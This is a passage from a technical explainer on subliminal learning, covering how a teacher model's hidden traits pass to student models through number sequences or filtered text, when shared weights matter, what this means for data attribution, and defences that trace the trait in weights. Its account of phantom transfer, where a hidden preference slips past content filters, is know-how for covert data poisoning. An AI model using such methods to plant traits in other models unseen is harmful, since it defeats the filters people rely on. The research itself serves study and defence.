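Multiplying this step by Δ shows whether it goes in the teacher's direction:

Δ · δ = η ‖JΔ‖².

A squared length can't be negative, so the student moves towards the teacher's weights whatever the inputs are about, unless the teacher's change doesn't affect the outputs (JΔ = 0).

A student that moves towards the teacher's weights also moves towards the teacher's trait if the teacher acquired that trait through one small gradient step on a loss that measures it. The teacher's update Δ then points in the direction that lowers this loss, so a small student step with a positive component along Δ lowers it too.

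The argument requires both models to start from the same weights, the student to match the teacher's outputs, and both changes to be small enough for J to stay roughly constant. It covers only the student's first step. Zhang and Chen found that, in small networks, students learned less once the teacher had moved far from the shared starting weights. Sharing those weights was not always enough for the student to pick up the teacher's behaviour. The pair trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals, then trained students to match its outputs on handwritten digits only. Small convolutional networks acquired almost none of the confusion.

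A model with two parameters, a and b, shows why the start matters. Suppose its liking for cats equals a, the number it writes equals a + b, and both parameters start at zero. The teacher learns to like cats by raising a to 1, so it writes 1. The table shows what happens when three students take one step of size ½ towards writing 1. All of them start at zero, but only one computes its number as the teacher does:

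| Student's number | Parameters after the step | Liking for cats |
|---|---|---|
| a + b, as in the teacher | a = ½, b = ½ | ½ |
| b | a = 0, b = ½ | 0 |
| b − a | a = −½, b = ½ | −½ |

If we measure this training example's influence on each student's liking for cats with the plain product of gradients, the example correctly scores positive for one student, zero for another and negative for the third.

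Li and colleagues used handwritten digits to test how much it matters that the teacher and student start from the same weights. Both networks had ten outputs for the digits and some extra outputs. They trained the teacher only to classify digits, and the student only to match the teacher's extra outputs on random noise. The student classified 75% of digits correctly when it started from the teacher's initial weights, and 9.5%, about chance, when it did not.

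In many of the language-model experiments, the teacher has the same weights as the student and differs only in its instructions, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for these cases in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that the instruction acts largely like a fixed vector added to the model's internal activity, and that fine-tuning on the numbers teaches the student a similar vector.

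### The same numbers in other models

Cloud and colleagues reported that a preference for owls did not transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, and that transfer largely needs a shared base model. Dubiński and colleagues found a similar result for letter counting. They trained a Qwen model to count letters and had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions. Training on these answers raised the original Qwen model's counting accuracy from 27.3% to 44.1%. Nemotron, a model from a different company, reached 9.5% after the same kind of training, compared with 9.3% for its control. Direct training on counting brought Nemotron to 80.9%, so it was able to learn the task.

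To look for the cause in the number sequences, Blank and colleagues extracted a vector for each of ten traits from Qwen and another from OLMo, then checked whether adding it helped the model predict sequences written under that trait. Each model's vectors helped it predict its own sequences, but OLMo's vectors made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) goes further and treats the teacher as essentially a random network when it writes the data, so that only a student with the same weights can recover the trait from the numbers.

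That account is too strict, because later work found weak transfer between different models. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained thousands of students on number sequences from teachers with a favourite animal, varying what the two models had in common. They counted how many students gave the animal a higher probability than every control student did. The table shows that share, and the median gain in probability among those students:

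| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

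The transfer between Pythia and OLMo is small but unlikely to be due to chance. In that comparison, 774 students beat every control, and chance would produce more than 229 such students only 5% of the time. The strongest results between Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's language ability.

"Initial weights" here means the random weights before pretraining. The theorem concerns the weights at the start of fine-tuning, which only the first row's models share. The other rows are therefore consistent with the theorem, and they show that a shared start, though sufficient under its conditions, isn't necessary.

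Feng and colleagues instructed Qwen2.5-7B to love cats, had it write one million number sequences, and then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same sequences. The Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80% of answers, depending on the training settings. The Llama student named them in a few percent, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training. Each setting had only one seed, but runs on 200,000 of the sequences, with two seeds per student, showed the same gap. Blank and colleagues had used 10,000 sequences, so they could easily have missed an effect as small as Llama's.

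The training method can matter as much as the model. After training on 25,800 sequences from a teacher model that preferred cats, a fully fine-tuned Qwen student named cats 3% of the time, while one trained with the smallest possible LoRA adapter named them 87% of the time. Feng and colleagues found that full fine-tuning also transfers the preference strongly, but needs far more sequences. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) had earlier concluded that the effect depends on LoRA.

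### Ordinary text carries more between models

Traits pass between model families more readily through ordinary text than through number sequences. Feng and colleagues describe phantom transfer, in which a teacher model with a hidden preference, such as for Catholicism, answers everyday instructions. Filters remove every answer that refers to the subject, but student models from other families still acquire the preference when trained on the remaining answers.

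The likely reason is that the filters miss some of the meaning. Feng and colleagues listed words that suggest Catholicism without naming it, such as "grace" and "reverence", and found that about one in 200 rows of the data contained one. When they had another language model judge a sample, it rejected about half of the rows with a listed word and 2% of the rest. In a test with one seed, students trained on data regenerated with this stricter filter named Catholicism about half as often. Any model that has learned what "grace" means can pick up such a hint, whatever its weights.

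*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that traits also transfer to different student models through preference pairs selected from an existing data set. But ordinary text doesn't guarantee transfer, since Nemotron learned nothing about counting from Qwen's written answers.

Harmless-looking data can affect more than one model. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) found that fine-tuning examples selected using one chat model also weakened the safety of others, including one from a different family.

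### When a correct score should not transfer

K and Søgaard require that flagged examples be likely to harm other models, which would count against a correct score here. Suppose someone mixes the million cat sequences into a larger data set. An accurate attribution method should find that they strongly promote Qwen's preference for cats and barely affect Llama's. The two models' rankings would disagree, and deleting the sequences would change Llama's answers by only a few percentage points, but neither result would show that the Qwen scores were wrong.

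A better check on those scores is to delete the flagged sequences and retrain Qwen from a new seed. If Qwen still prefers cats, either the scores did not identify the cause or enough similar sequences remain to produce the preference. A test on Llama is informative only if training on the full data changes Llama, and checking that takes one more training run.

This defence is weaker for wrong labels, because a flipped label conflicts with the correct ones in any model's training data. If deleting supposedly mislabelled emails helps one spam filter and no other, the scores could still plausibly be wrong. Openly bad advice is an intermediate case, because the flags on it partly transferred between language models.

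Low scores from one model also don't show that the data is safe for another. If a Llama teacher had generated the sequences, they might well have received low scores from Qwen. Tang and colleagues found a related problem within a single model's pretraining. Teachers made from an earlier saved copy of Pythia generated numbers that changed later copies more than they changed the earlier copy. Scoring the numbers with the earlier copy would therefore understate their effect on the finished model. Swapping teacher and student could also change the amount of transfer considerably, even between models of the same size and architecture.

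Even for a model that the sequences do change, it would be hard to choose which sequences to delete. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies as the first numbers in its replies. In Pythia, these random sequences kept 40–92% of the transfer, so a large part of the signal lay in how often each number appeared across the whole data set. In OLMo, they kept only 5–36%. Earlier studies of larger chat models found that shuffling the numbers across replies removed most of the effect.

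Deleting most of the sequences also might not be enough. Feng and colleagues' smallest adapters acquired the preference from 10,000 sequences, which is how many would remain after removing 98% of a set of 500,000. Removing everything the teacher wrote would be simpler, if someone had recorded which model wrote each sequence.

### Looking for the trait in the weights

Schrodi and colleagues traced the signal to "divergence tokens", the tokens at the rare positions where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers. Leaving these tokens out of the loss can prevent transfer, but finding them requires knowing which trait to look for.

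Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, remove that requirement by examining changes in weights instead of scoring examples. They have one teacher write data sets for several unrelated tasks, fine-tune the same base model separately on each, and record how its weights change. The trait should push the weights in much the same direction every time, while the tasks push them in different directions. If Δ̄ is the average change and S is a table of how the changes vary between data sets, the estimated trait direction is

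S⁻¹Δ̄.

Multiplying by S⁻¹ shrinks the directions that vary a lot from task to task, much as the inverse Hessian in an influence function shrinks directions that the rest of the data constrains.

In tests on animal preferences in Qwen2.5-7B, strengthening the estimated direction made the model mention the preferred animal in answers on unrelated subjects, which revealed the trait. Removing the direction suppressed the preference and barely reduced performance on the tasks.

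The method assumes that the trait doesn't help with the tasks and that every data set transmits it about equally. The method can repair a model without identifying any sequence to delete, but the direction it finds applies only to models with the same base weights.
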